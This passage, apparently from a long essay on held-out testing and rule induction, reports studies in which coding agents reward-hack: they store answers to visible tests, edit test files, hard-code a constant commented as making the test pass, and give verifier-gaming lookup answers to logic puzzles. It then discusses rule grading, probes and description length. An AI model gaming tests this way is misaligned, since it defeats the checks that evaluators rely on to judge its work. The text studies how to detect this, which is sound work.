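To check this reading, they used language models and human reviewers to classify each solution. They distinguished reward hacks, such as stored answers to particular tests, from *heuristics*, which are general methods that work on many of the test inputs but do not solve the whole problem. The next table gives the results for Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, on the 145 problems with a clear answer key.

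| Outcome | Honest attempts | Heuristics | Reward hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 61 | 3 | 0 |
| Passed only the visible tests | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Failed a visible test | 49 | 24 | 2 |

The classes matched the reviewers' judgements only roughly. Two of the three reward hacks failed even the visible tests, because the agent had stored only some of the answers. Searching for reward hacking only among solutions that pass every visible test would miss these two.

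Across all three agents and all 154 problems, the middle class contained 14 solutions: seven reward hacks, three heuristics and four honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Each of the four failed exactly one hidden test, whereas a pure lookup table would usually fail most of the hidden tests.

Gabor and colleagues advise developers to treat even one failed hidden test as a reason to read the program, because agents often mix a real method with stored answers and so pass many of the hidden tests.

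The three heuristics in the top row are a more serious problem because they passed both suites. The contest's tests covered the possible inputs poorly, and the random split left the hidden suite with the same weakness. Six of Claude Code's heuristics passed the visible tests, and the hidden tests caught only three of them.

Language models that read the programs did better. On the problems with a clear key, GPT-5 missed no known case of reward hacking and raised one false alarm. But the study had only 12 confirmed cases to test the models against, and the reviewers did not read every unflagged solution, so some cases may have gone undetected. Contest programs are also short, which makes them easier to assess than a large system.

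Another option is to hide tests of a different kind from the visible ones. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a method for building agents, such as ones that handle customers' refunds. The method hides 30% to 60% of the tests. The hidden tests include reworded requests, boundary cases such as an order worth exactly the refund limit, and *metamorphic tests*, which check that a particular change in the input leads to the right change in the output.

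In everyday use, the method moves any hidden test the agent fails into the visible suite and rebuilds the agent. This may improve the agent, but the moved test can no longer serve as held-out evidence.

### Honest bugs and faulty tests

The gap between visible and hidden test results is an exact measure of reward hacking only in special settings. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) creates one from an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit its solution, the problem statement and the test file that checks the answer. The researchers can separately check whether the answer solves the original problem. A wrong answer that passes the test shows that the model changed the test or the problem.

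Khalifa and colleagues then moved on to general programming problems, where they showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They warn that here, passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking", because a simple mistake can have the same result.

In one of their examples, the program may rearrange a list of numbers and reduce any of them. The first number must end up as 1, and neighbouring numbers may differ by at most 1. The task is to find the largest number the list can then contain.

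A model wrote a program that correctly sorts each list and reduces any number that is too far above the one before it, but doesn't set the first number to 1. All three visible lists already contained a 1, so the mistake didn't affect their results. For [3, 4], the program returns 4 instead of the correct 2. The code contains no stored answers and no other sign that the model tailored it to the tests.

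In another of their cases, the task was to find the largest number smaller than *n* that divides *n* evenly. The visible inputs were 3 and 7, both prime, so the right answer was 1 each time. The model's program returned 1 for every input. A learner with a mistaken rule could have given the same answers, but the model wrote in a code comment that the constant was there to make the test pass.

To separate the two kinds of failure, Khalifa and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-nano, check each program for values copied from the visible tests or constants used in place of a method. They measured agreement between its labels and people's labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, so the labels are useful but not fully reliable.

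By this measure, reward hacking spread from the arithmetic game to other programming tasks. Before training on the game, 4% of the solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests on the HumanEval problems were reward hacks, compared with 41% after training. The training began with worked solutions from another model, about 1.2% of which involved cheating, and continued with rewards for passing the test.

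The percentages leave out programs that failed the visible tests. If they were included, a model too weak to pass any test would appear never to cheat. But the percentages also leave out failed attempts at cheating, like the two in Gabor and colleagues' table.

A program can also fail a hidden test because the test is faulty. The teacher's rule, "return the largest number", does not cover empty lists. A hidden test that requires 0 in that case will fail a program that reports an error, although both choices fit the rule. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) calls such tests *overspecified* because they check details that the specification leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message.

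The study used two language models to find tasks with overspecified tests in collections of real software problems, and another to loosen those tests. It then rescored existing solutions. On the flagged tasks, 61% of the solutions that had failed only the evaluation tests passed the loosened ones. Some of these may still be wrong, since a test loosened to accept more correct solutions can also accept incorrect ones.

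Tests that reject valid answers can also encourage the behaviour that hidden tests are supposed to detect, because an agent with a correct method may have no other way to pass them. Nine problems in a study by Gabor and colleagues had tests that accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's agent Codex stored answers in four of those nine, compared with one of the 145 clear problems.

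A task that no solver ever passes should therefore be checked for faults before anyone calls it hard. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team found that faulty tasks were much more common among the programming tasks one of its models never solved than among those it solved often. Some of the faulty tasks had instructions too vague to act on, and others had tests that did not match the instructions. As with the ambiguous grid puzzles, evaluators have to correct the tasks before they interpret the failures.

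### Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle

In some logic puzzles, a model is given a few labelled objects and must write a rule that explains the labels. A program then checks the rule on those same objects and no hidden ones, so a lookup table passes.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a way to catch answers that list each example's label instead of giving a rule, without writing new puzzles. In their example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A shortcut answer just states that train0 goes east and train1 goes west.

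Their method, *isomorphic perturbation testing*, has three steps:

1. Check the model's answer on the original puzzle.
2. Give every train and car a new name, but keep each car's colour and other features, and keep it attached to the same train.
3. Check the same answer on the renamed puzzle.

The two puzzles are *isomorphic*, meaning they have the same structure under different names. The rule about red cars works on both, but the list of labels fails on the second because train0 no longer exists. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The tester doesn't need a second answer from the model, or a new answer key, since each train keeps its label.

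Adding 1 to every number does something similar for the teacher's lists. The visible examples become [2, 5, 8], [3, 6] and [4, 9, 10], and the right answers are 8, 6 and 10. The lookup table fails because it has no entries for these lists. "Largest odd number" also fails, because it gives 5 for the first list. But "last number" passes again, because the lists are still in ascending order.

Renaming can expose a wrong rule only if the rule depends on something the renaming changes. If every eastbound train has a car that is both red and short, and no westbound train has a red or short car, then "has a red car" and "has a short car" will both pass the renaming test. The tester needs new trains to tell those two rules apart.

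Helff and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 train puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. Their project's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* repeats the test on many more models, and the table shows a selection of its results. "General rules" are answers that passed both checks, though such an answer is not always the rule the puzzle's designer intended.

| Model | General rules | Shortcuts, out of 1,000 answers |
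|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 80.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 79.5% | 83 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 66.0% | 0 |
| o3 Mini | 62.2% | 140 |
| GPT-5 Nano, medium reasoning effort | 47.0% | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 45.0% | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 38.5% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 32.2% | 0 |

Some shortcuts listed the trains openly. Others looked like general rules but still depended on the names of particular objects, so checking only their form would have missed them. About 92% of the shortcuts in the original study were in the harder half of the puzzles, which suggests that models often fell back on them when they could not find a rule.

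Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a kind of training in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards those that pass. In their study, no model without this training produced a shortcut. But two of the OLMo-3 models with this training also produced none, and GPT-5 Nano alone accounted for nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts. The researchers had to assume which training OpenAI had used for its models.

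They also report that more reasoning leads to more shortcuts. GPT-5 Mini's count rose from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high. On the leaderboard, however, GPT-5 Nano's count rose from 70 to 368 and then fell to 325, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B's count rose from 4 to 57 and then fell to 11.

A training experiment gives better evidence of a cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. The copies differed only in the source of their reward, which was the check on the original puzzle for one and the check on the renamed puzzle for the other.

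For the first copy, the two checks gave similar scores until about step 250. The score on the original puzzles then kept rising while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. Training with the weaker check was enough for the model to learn shortcuts, though this result comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

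## Checking the rule itself as well as its answers

A tester can also find a wrong rule by asking the learner to state its rule. If the learner in the list example replies "take the last number", the tester knows the rule is wrong without finding a list where it fails. Researchers have compared the explanations behind competing answers, and trained models on small new tasks to see which rule they carry over.

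### Asking for the rule and grading it

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues graded both answers and stated rules on ConceptARC, the collection of grid puzzles behind ConceptARC-100. They used 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". Each task had only one test grid, and the solver had to produce the output and state the rule in words.

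The researchers tested three models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. In the visual version, the models saw pictures. The human results came from an earlier study, which showed people pictures and collected their rules only when they had solved the task.

Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into three classes:

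- *Correct-intended* rules fit the examples and use the idea the designer had in mind.
- *Correct-unintended* rules fit the examples but use some other idea.
- *Incorrect* rules do not fit the examples.

In one task, the right output is the colour in the middle of a line of cells. Claude's rule began "Find all values that appear with the minimum frequency in the input grid" and then took the second smallest of those values. This gave the right answer, but the digits are only labels for colours, so their size should not matter. If the designer swapped the colours around, the rule could pick a colour other than the middle one.

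Some unintended rules are not rivals in the sense used here. For a task about "inside and outside", Gemini recoloured a cell if it touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. This rule is close to a definition of "outside" and may agree with the intended rule on every grid the task could contain. Beger and colleagues class it as unintended because it works cell by cell and doesn't treat the shapes as objects. They don't regard such rules as wrong, only as different from the ideas the tasks were meant to test.

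### Right answers with unintended rules

With text input and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right. People got 73% right from pictures. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

The graders could not classify about 19% of the human rules, because people had given unclear rules or none. Leaving those out raises the human figure from 7% to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People saw no digits, so they could not have used shortcuts based on them. Nobody has tested whether they would if given the text version. A count of certain words in the rules gives some further evidence of a real difference. The human rules mentioned objects such as squares and lines more often than the models' rules did, and mentioned cells, rows and values less often. The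 researchers call this count preliminary because they chose the words by hand.

With text input, o3 gave an unintended rule in about 137 tasks. Its output on the single held-out test grid was right in 76 of them and wrong in 61, so the grid exposed the rule less than half the time.

In the visual version, grid accuracy instead understates how often o3 found the intended rule. Only 29.2% of its grids were right, but 40.0% of its rules were the intended ones. The researchers attributed errors in about half of its solutions at least partly to misreading the pictures, for example getting the size of the grid wrong. The next table compares the two measures. Its intended-rule figures for the text version combine the study's results for right and wrong grids.

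| Model and input | Right grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, pictures | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With text input, o3 got about 20 percentage points more grids right than Claude, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Some of the gap comes from formatting, since accepting grids in the wrong format would raise Claude's score to 59.2%. Most of the rest comes from cases where Claude stated the intended rule but produced a wrong grid, and cases where o3 produced a right grid with an unintended rule.

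Grading rules takes judgement. One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed any disagreement. In a separate check, four researchers independently classified the same 192 rules. On average, any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules, with a kappa of 0.70. This agreement is good, but differences of a few points could still come from the grading.

A model's rule for a given task can also change between attempts. When the researchers gave each model 48 test grids three times, the overall percentages were stable, but the rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of the grids. A single stated rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually solves a task.

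Newer models have since replaced all three, and Beger and colleagues did not grade the rules of any successor. They did run a preliminary test of GPT-5.2 on two other collections of grid puzzles, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". Like renaming the trains in the logic puzzles, this leaves each puzzle's structure unchanged. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 was 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with digits, and 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to rely on the digits. But symbols may also be harder to process, so even a model with the right rule might lose some accuracy.

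### Whether the stated rule is the one used

Grading stated rules assumes that the solver used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's stated rule matched the grid it had produced, whether or not the grid was correct. The rule matched more than 90% of the time for every model in both versions, and 98.1% of the time for o3 with text, so the stated rules were usually related to the answers.

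A match between a learner's stated rule and its answer is weaker evidence when several rules would give the same answer. Suppose a learner says its rule is "largest number" but actually follows "last number". Its answer for [2, 6, 9] is 9, which fits both rules. Only a list whose last number isn't its largest, such as [9, 2, 6], would reveal the difference. A match on a wrong answer is more convincing. If a learner states an unusual rule and then produces the exact wrong grid that rule predicts, it probably used the rule, because few others would lead to the same mistake.

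A tester can turn a stated rule into a program and run it on held-out cases, which avoids relying on a person's reading of the rule. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) with GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's. In one of their collections of puzzles, which used lists of numbers, GPT-4 saw a few lists with their outputs, stated a rule in words, and then translated it into Python. The researchers ran the program on new lists.

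When GPT-4 answered the new lists directly, it got 65.1% of them right, but got every list right in only 39.6% of the puzzles. A program made from its first stated rule got fewer lists right, 51.6%, but solved slightly more puzzles completely, 42.4%. The program applied the same rule to every list, whereas direct answers could be right on some lists without following any one rule. The best version solved 61.2% of the puzzles completely. It proposed five rules at a time and had up to three rounds to improve them, using the visible examples on which the best rule so far had failed.

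GPT-4 was much worse at applying its own rules than at writing them. In a task based on the nonsense-word instructions of Lake and colleagues, a program applying GPT-4's rules completely solved more than 80% of the problem sets. When GPT-4 applied the same rules itself, it completely solved almost none. With pictures, o3 showed a similar gap between stating a rule and applying it.

Running the stated rule therefore tests the statement, and the tester still has to test the learner. Comparing the two on a diagnostic item gives more information than either alone. For [9, 2, 6], where the right answer is 9, there are four main possibilities:

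| Learner's answer | Answer from its stated rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | The learner has the right rule, or another rule that also gives 9 |
| 6 | 6 | The learner states and follows "last number" |
| 6 | 9 | The learner slipped, or follows a rule it did not state |
| 9 | 6 | The learner worded its rule badly, or follows a better one |

Translating the rule into a program can also introduce errors. A translator with information about the task might silently correct a badly worded rule, and the program would then pass tests that the stated rule should fail. Qiu and colleagues examined some of the programs and found that they often represented the stated rules faithfully.

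### Comparing the explanations behind different answers

A tester who has several answers to the same question, each with an explanation, can compare the explanations before choosing. The independent researcher Land (2026) used this idea in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* to solve the benchmark's grid puzzles. Several rules often fit a puzzle's examples, and ARC-AGI-2 allows two guesses for each test grid.

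Land's solver works in three steps:

1. Three language models produce up to 29 candidate answers, working from text, from pictures or by writing code. Each answer comes with an explanation or a program.
2. A judge, which is another call to GPT-5.2, reads all the candidates together and picks the two answers it considers most likely. It can also build a new answer from parts of several candidates. Three judges do this separately.
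3. Each judge's first choice gets two points and its second choice gets one. The two answers with the most points become the solver's guesses.

The usual alternative, taking the most common answers, fails when most candidates have adopted the same wrong rule. Land also tried a judge that scored explanations for logical consistency. This was unreliable because an explanation can account for the examples logically and still use a rule that fails on the test grid.

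The solver scored 72.9% on tasks that the benchmark's organisers do not publish. When they announced the result in February 2026, the best single model on their leaderboard had scored 54.2%, although newer models soon narrowed the gap. On the public tasks, where Land could inspect every answer, the solver got 128 of 167 test grids right. The judges' choices solved seven more grids than the two most common answers would have, and in all seven the right answer was a minority one. A judge solved one further grid by combining parts of several wrong candidates.

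In one of the seven cases, the rule stamped a pattern onto the grid wherever a marker appeared. Twelve candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and one was right. The judge wrote that the candidates agreed about the stamping but not about what to do when a stamp would run over the edge of the grid. Some cut the stamp off at the edge and others left it out, and the examples did not show which was correct. The judge used one guess for each version.

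This was a sensible use of two guesses, but the judge had not worked out which rule was right, and with only one guess it would still have had to choose. Reading the explanations showed where the candidates disagreed, which counting identical answers could not have done.

The judges also failed to choose a correct candidate for 17 grids. In one of these puzzles, the examples showed water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls that blocked it. Most candidates ignored the walls. The judge noted that most candidates agreed and discarded the few that differed, including the correct ones. For another 21 grids, none of the 29 candidates was right, so no selection method could have helped.

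Land did not compare this judge with one that saw only the answer grids. The gain over voting may therefore come from GPT-5.2 solving the puzzle again with a list of possible answers, and the explanations may have added little. The comparison comes from a single run, and a repeat might give a different number than seven. The candidates appeared in the same order for all three judges, which could favour some positions, and a judge may also prefer longer explanations or ones written in its own style. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

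Another weakness for a tester is that the method relies on a wrong explanation containing some sign of its mistake, but an explanation based on "last number" describes the teacher's three examples accurately. Comparing it with one based on "largest number" shows that the two give different answers for [9, 2, 6], but not which is right, so the comparison is most useful for finding diagnostic items.

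### Training the learner on a small new task

Some learners can't state a rule. A network trained only to predict a planet's next position, for example, outputs only coordinates. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for such cases called an *inductive bias probe*. The probe trains a network on small new tasks and examines how the network generalizes from them to new inputs.

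Suppose a learner has seen only ascending lists and always gets them right. The tester gives it a new task with two examples, [1, 4] → 5 and [2, 6, 7] → 8, which fit both "largest number plus one" and "last number plus one". If the learner then answers 10 for [9, 2, 6], it has probably carried over "largest number" from the earlier task, and if it answers 7, it has probably carried over "last number".

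The full method repeats this many times:

1. The tester names the facts that a learner with the intended rule would use, which the researchers call the *state*. For planets, the state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. The tester makes many small training sets in which the answer depends only on the state.
3. The tester fine-tunes a separate copy of the network on each set.
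4. Every copy answers the same new inputs. If the network uses the state, inputs with similar states should get similar answers, and inputs with different states should usually get different ones.

The probe measures whether the answers vary with the state. It does not score them as right or wrong, because many rules can fit a small training set. The researchers compared the results with those of a simple model that received the state directly.

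They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then made 100 training sets of 100 examples each and applied the probe. The network often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with similar states.

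A second test used Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predicted forces. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model given the true state.

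These formulas show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but the network may not have used any of them. A search for a short formula returns the best fit it can find, even when the predictions follow no simple law. The five different results are consistent with the researchers' explanation that the network had learned separate shortcuts instead of one general law.

The task may also have been unfair, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, which the network could not have worked out from the planet's positions. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects its orbit. This problem cannot explain the poor results for our own solar system, where the researchers had scaled each planet's forces to the same maximum, which removes the effect of mass. It also does not apply to a further experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can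 be worked out from their movements. The formula there was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which falls with distance but is still not Newton's.

Vafa and colleagues found clearer evidence of the rival rule in the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and each network's top prediction for the next move was legal at least about 90% of the time. But when they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the results were often wrong, though many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones.

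The probe led to the same conclusion. The networks treated two different boards more alike if both allowed the same next moves. Keeping track of which moves are legal next is enough to predict a legal move, so the original training did not require the networks to learn more. Networks with better probe results tended to do better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

The method assumes that the tester can name the right state in advance. A poor result shows that the network doesn't rely on that state, but the tester has to make another guess, like the one about legal moves, to find out what it does use. The method also assumes that fine-tuning reveals what the network had already learned, but fine-tuning changes the network, and a different training procedure or more examples might give another result.

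### A reply that changed how the network was trained

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked whether the failure on planets came from Vafa and colleagues' training setup. They simplified the problem to one planet moving around a fixed sun and changed three things.

The first was how the network received positions. The earlier network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from data which bins lay next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. Errors in position also cause errors in the distances that gravity depends on, so they gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

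This created a new problem, because small errors built up as a network predicted one position after another, and the planet sometimes fell into the sun or flew away. The second change added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to cope with slightly wrong inputs.

The third change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends on its current position and velocity, and the last two positions are enough to estimate both. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them with a force.

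To see which method a network used, the researchers looked for the relevant quantities in its internal activity. They used *linear probes*, each of which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal values. The next table gives the R² of the best probes.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

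The network with the short history represented the force almost perfectly, and the one with the long history represented the ellipse almost perfectly. The network with the long history made more accurate predictions. A developer who chose by held-out score would therefore pick the network that fits ellipses, even if the aim was to find one that had learned Newton's law.

The reply shows that this type of network can avoid the earlier failure, but we don't know whether the new networks would pass the earlier test, because Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune them on forces. A linear probe shows that a quantity can be calculated from a network's internal values, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. The force was also easier to work out here, because the sun was the same in every orbit and only the planet's distance from it mattered.

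Liu and colleagues also relied on knowing the answer when they chose to use two past positions, because Newton's equation needs two. They present the choice as a general assumption that the near future depends on the recent past, which is weaker than building in the law of gravity. A researcher studying an unknown law would have to try several numbers of past positions. They would also need some way to tell which network had found the right rule, since choosing by prediction error would have led them to the wrong one.

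Liu and colleagues expect a network that has learned forces to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. The two methods agree on every orbit in the study's data because a single planet moving around a fixed sun follows an ellipse. A test item that distinguishes them would need something that disturbs the ellipse, such as a second planet heavy enough to pull the first off its path.

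## How description length ranks rules that fit the same examples

Sometimes no available case can distinguish between the rules that fit the visible examples. The planet networks, for instance, could compute positions from ellipses or from forces, and both methods gave the same positions for every orbit in the data. In such cases, a common choice is the rule with the shortest description.

The *minimum description length principle* (MDL) turns this preference into a calculation. Jorma Rissanen developed it in a series of papers from 1978 onwards. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any regularity in a set of data can be used to describe the data in fewer symbols. The more a rule shortens the description, the more regularity it has captured.

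### Bits for the rule and bits for its exceptions

The simplest form of MDL is a *two-part code*. One part describes a rule H, and the other describes the data D with the help of that rule. The *description length* is the sum of the two:

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the rule. L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to recover the data once the rule is known. MDL selects the rule with the smallest L(H) + L(D|H).

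Suppose the teacher writes rules in a small language of 16 symbols: the ten digits and six words. Each symbol takes 4 bits, because 2⁴ = 16. The lookup table for [1, 4, 7] → 7, [2, 5] → 5 and [3, 8, 9] → 9 contains 11 numbers, so it takes 44 bits, ignoring punctuation. If the language has a word for "last number", the rule consisting of that word takes only 4 bits. Both rules give all three answers correctly, so neither needs extra bits for the data.

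The description length of "largest number" depends on the vocabulary. It is 4 bits if the language has a word for it, and 12 bits if the language can only express it with the three symbols "sort, ascending, last". MDL therefore rules out the table in either language, but it can't be relied on to find the intended rule. The two general rules tie if the language has a word for "largest"; otherwise the wrong rule is 8 bits shorter.

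Even the case for rejecting the table is weaker than it looks, because three examples are too few for the longer version of "largest number" to save any bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-part code as a message from Alice to Bob, who already has the inputs and needs only the answers. Alice could therefore skip the rule and send "7, 5, 9" in 12 bits, the same length as the rule. With 100 examples, the answers alone would take 400 bits and the rule would still take 12.

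Examples that contradict a rule make its total longer, because the description then has to list the exceptions. Suppose the teacher adds [9, 2, 6] → 9 in the language without a word for "largest". To keep "last number", the sender must say which of the four examples is the exception (2 bits) and give the right answer (4 bits). In general, *k* exceptions among *n* examples cost

log₂ C(n, k) + 4k bits

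where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* examples from *n*. The sender also has to say how many exceptions there are, but that can cost the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

| Examples | Exceptions to "last number" | Total for "last number" | Total for "largest number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 bits | 12 bits |
| 4 | 1 | 4 + 6 = 10 bits | 12 bits |
| 8 | 1 | 4 + 7 = 11 bits | 12 bits |
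| 8 | 2 | 4 + 12.8 = 16.8 bits | 12 bits |
| 32 | 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 bits | 12 bits |

The wrong rule plus its list of exceptions is still shorter than the correct rule when one of four examples contradicts it, but not when two of eight do. It is also longer when one of 32 examples contradicts it, because identifying the exception takes more bits when there are more examples.

MDL is more lenient than the version space, where a single counterexample permanently eliminates a rule. This helps when the data may contain errors. A polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass exactly through any *n* points, even slightly wrong ones, but such a curve often predicts new points badly. Every coefficient adds to the description length, so MDL tends to select a simpler curve that misses the points slightly. But a teacher who trusts the answer key has no reason to treat [9, 2, 6] as a possible error, and can reject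 "last number" at once.

Ferré (2021), in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, wrote a program for grid puzzles that describes each grid as a set of shapes, plus an exception list of any cells the description gets wrong. In one grid, a yellow square of four cells lies on a red square of 16. Describing the grid as a single red square leaves four cells to correct, while describing it as a single yellow square leaves 12. The two descriptions are otherwise the same length, so the program ranks the red one higher.

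### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

A natural response to the tie is to look for a language that doesn't depend on the teacher's vocabulary. The most general candidates are programming languages that can express any computation. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program in one such language that prints the data and stops. Grünwald gives the example of a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001, which has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. For a string recording 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the string.

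Nobody can use this measure directly, because no program can find the shortest program for every set of data. Practical versions of MDL therefore use more limited languages.

Kolmogorov complexity still depends on the programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that the shortest programs for any data differ in length by at most *c* bits. The proof uses an *interpreter*, a program written in A that runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program, so the shortest A program is longer than the shortest B program by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds with A and B swapped.

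For a million bits of data, a constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters. For three short lists, it can decide everything. Grünwald warns that with small samples, the chosen rule may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax. The list example needs a difference of only 8 bits:

| Language | "Last number" | "Largest number" | Shorter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a word for each | 4 bits | 4 bits | Neither |
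| Builds "largest" from "sort, ascending, last" | 4 bits | 12 bits | "Last number" |
| Builds "last" from "reverse, then, first" | 12 bits | 4 bits | "Largest number" |

More data does not always make the constant unimportant. Ascending lists add no bits to either rule's description length, so after a million of them "last number" would still be 8 bits shorter in the second language. The constant becomes small compared with the length of the data, but it still accounts for the entire difference between the two rules.

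Examples that contradict a rule remove the advantage a description language gives it. If a quarter of the examples contradict "last number", each example adds about 1.8 bits to that rule's total on average. At that rate, even a 1,000-bit advantage would be gone after about 555 examples.

Description length also favours "all emeralds are green" over Goodman's "all emeralds are grue" in ordinary English, because the grue hypothesis has to mention a time. But adding "grue" and "bleen" to the language makes the grue hypothesis the simpler one, so *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue among the problems that need more work, even though it favours this approach to induction.

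The fifty-number rule from earlier has the same symmetry. In a language with the words "largest", "first", "if" and "shorter than", the rule "largest if shorter than 50, otherwise first" takes six symbols, or 24 bits, counting the 5 and the 0 separately. "Largest number" takes 4 bits. Now suppose another language has no words for "largest" or "first" but has these two:

- "Lar", which means the largest number in a list shorter than fifty, and the first number in any other list
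- "Fir", which means the first number in a list shorter than fifty, and the largest number in any other list

In this language, the rule with the cut-off costs 4 bits. "Largest number" becomes "lar if shorter than 50, otherwise fir" and costs 24.

One reply from supporters of description length is that some languages are fairer than others. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests the assembly code of simple processors, the basic instructions built into a chip, as a rather unbiased choice. Few engineers would build "lar" into a chip, but they would leave it out because of their experience with useful operations. The claim that the language is neutral therefore rests partly on the kind of past experience that Goodman called entrenchment.

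The other reply is that predictions based on different languages agree in the long run. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that gives more weight to data with shorter programs, with each extra bit halving a program's weight. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains that two such predictors based on different languages almost surely converge as data accumulate, because the invariance theorem limits how far their starting weights can differ.

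Nobody can say in advance that the data so far is enough. One language gives a string of zeros a shorter program than a string of ten zeros followed by ones, and another language does the reverse. Predictors based on these two languages can therefore disagree about the next digit after ten zeros. Neth similarly points out that convergence gives no reason to expect green rather than grue after any particular number of emeralds. *Law without law* (2017) describes the same limit using a property that reverses after some very large number of observations, N. Its guarantee that past regularities will continue applies only after enough observations, so it does not rule out a switch at N.

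Neth also argues that the two usual defences of Solomonoff's method conflict. One is that people can use computable approximations, since the method itself is uncomputable. The other is that more data will correct a bad choice of language. But for any computable predictor, someone can construct a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts, and the predictor gives that whole sequence a probability of zero. Different approximations can rule out different sequences in this way, so they may never converge, and a person who uses one can't rely on more data to correct the choice of language.

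Designers of neural networks face a similar choice. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), the most general two-part codes also give lengths that differ by at most a constant, but a designer still has much freedom in choosing one. How the designer measures the length of a network's weights in effect sets the network's inductive bias.

### How often a short rule can fail

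Description length is a more reliable guide to how well a rule will do on more cases of the same kind. If someone fixes the language in advance and then finds a short rule that fits many independent examples, the rule is unlikely to fail often on new cases from the same source. Researchers call this result the *Occam bound*, after the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

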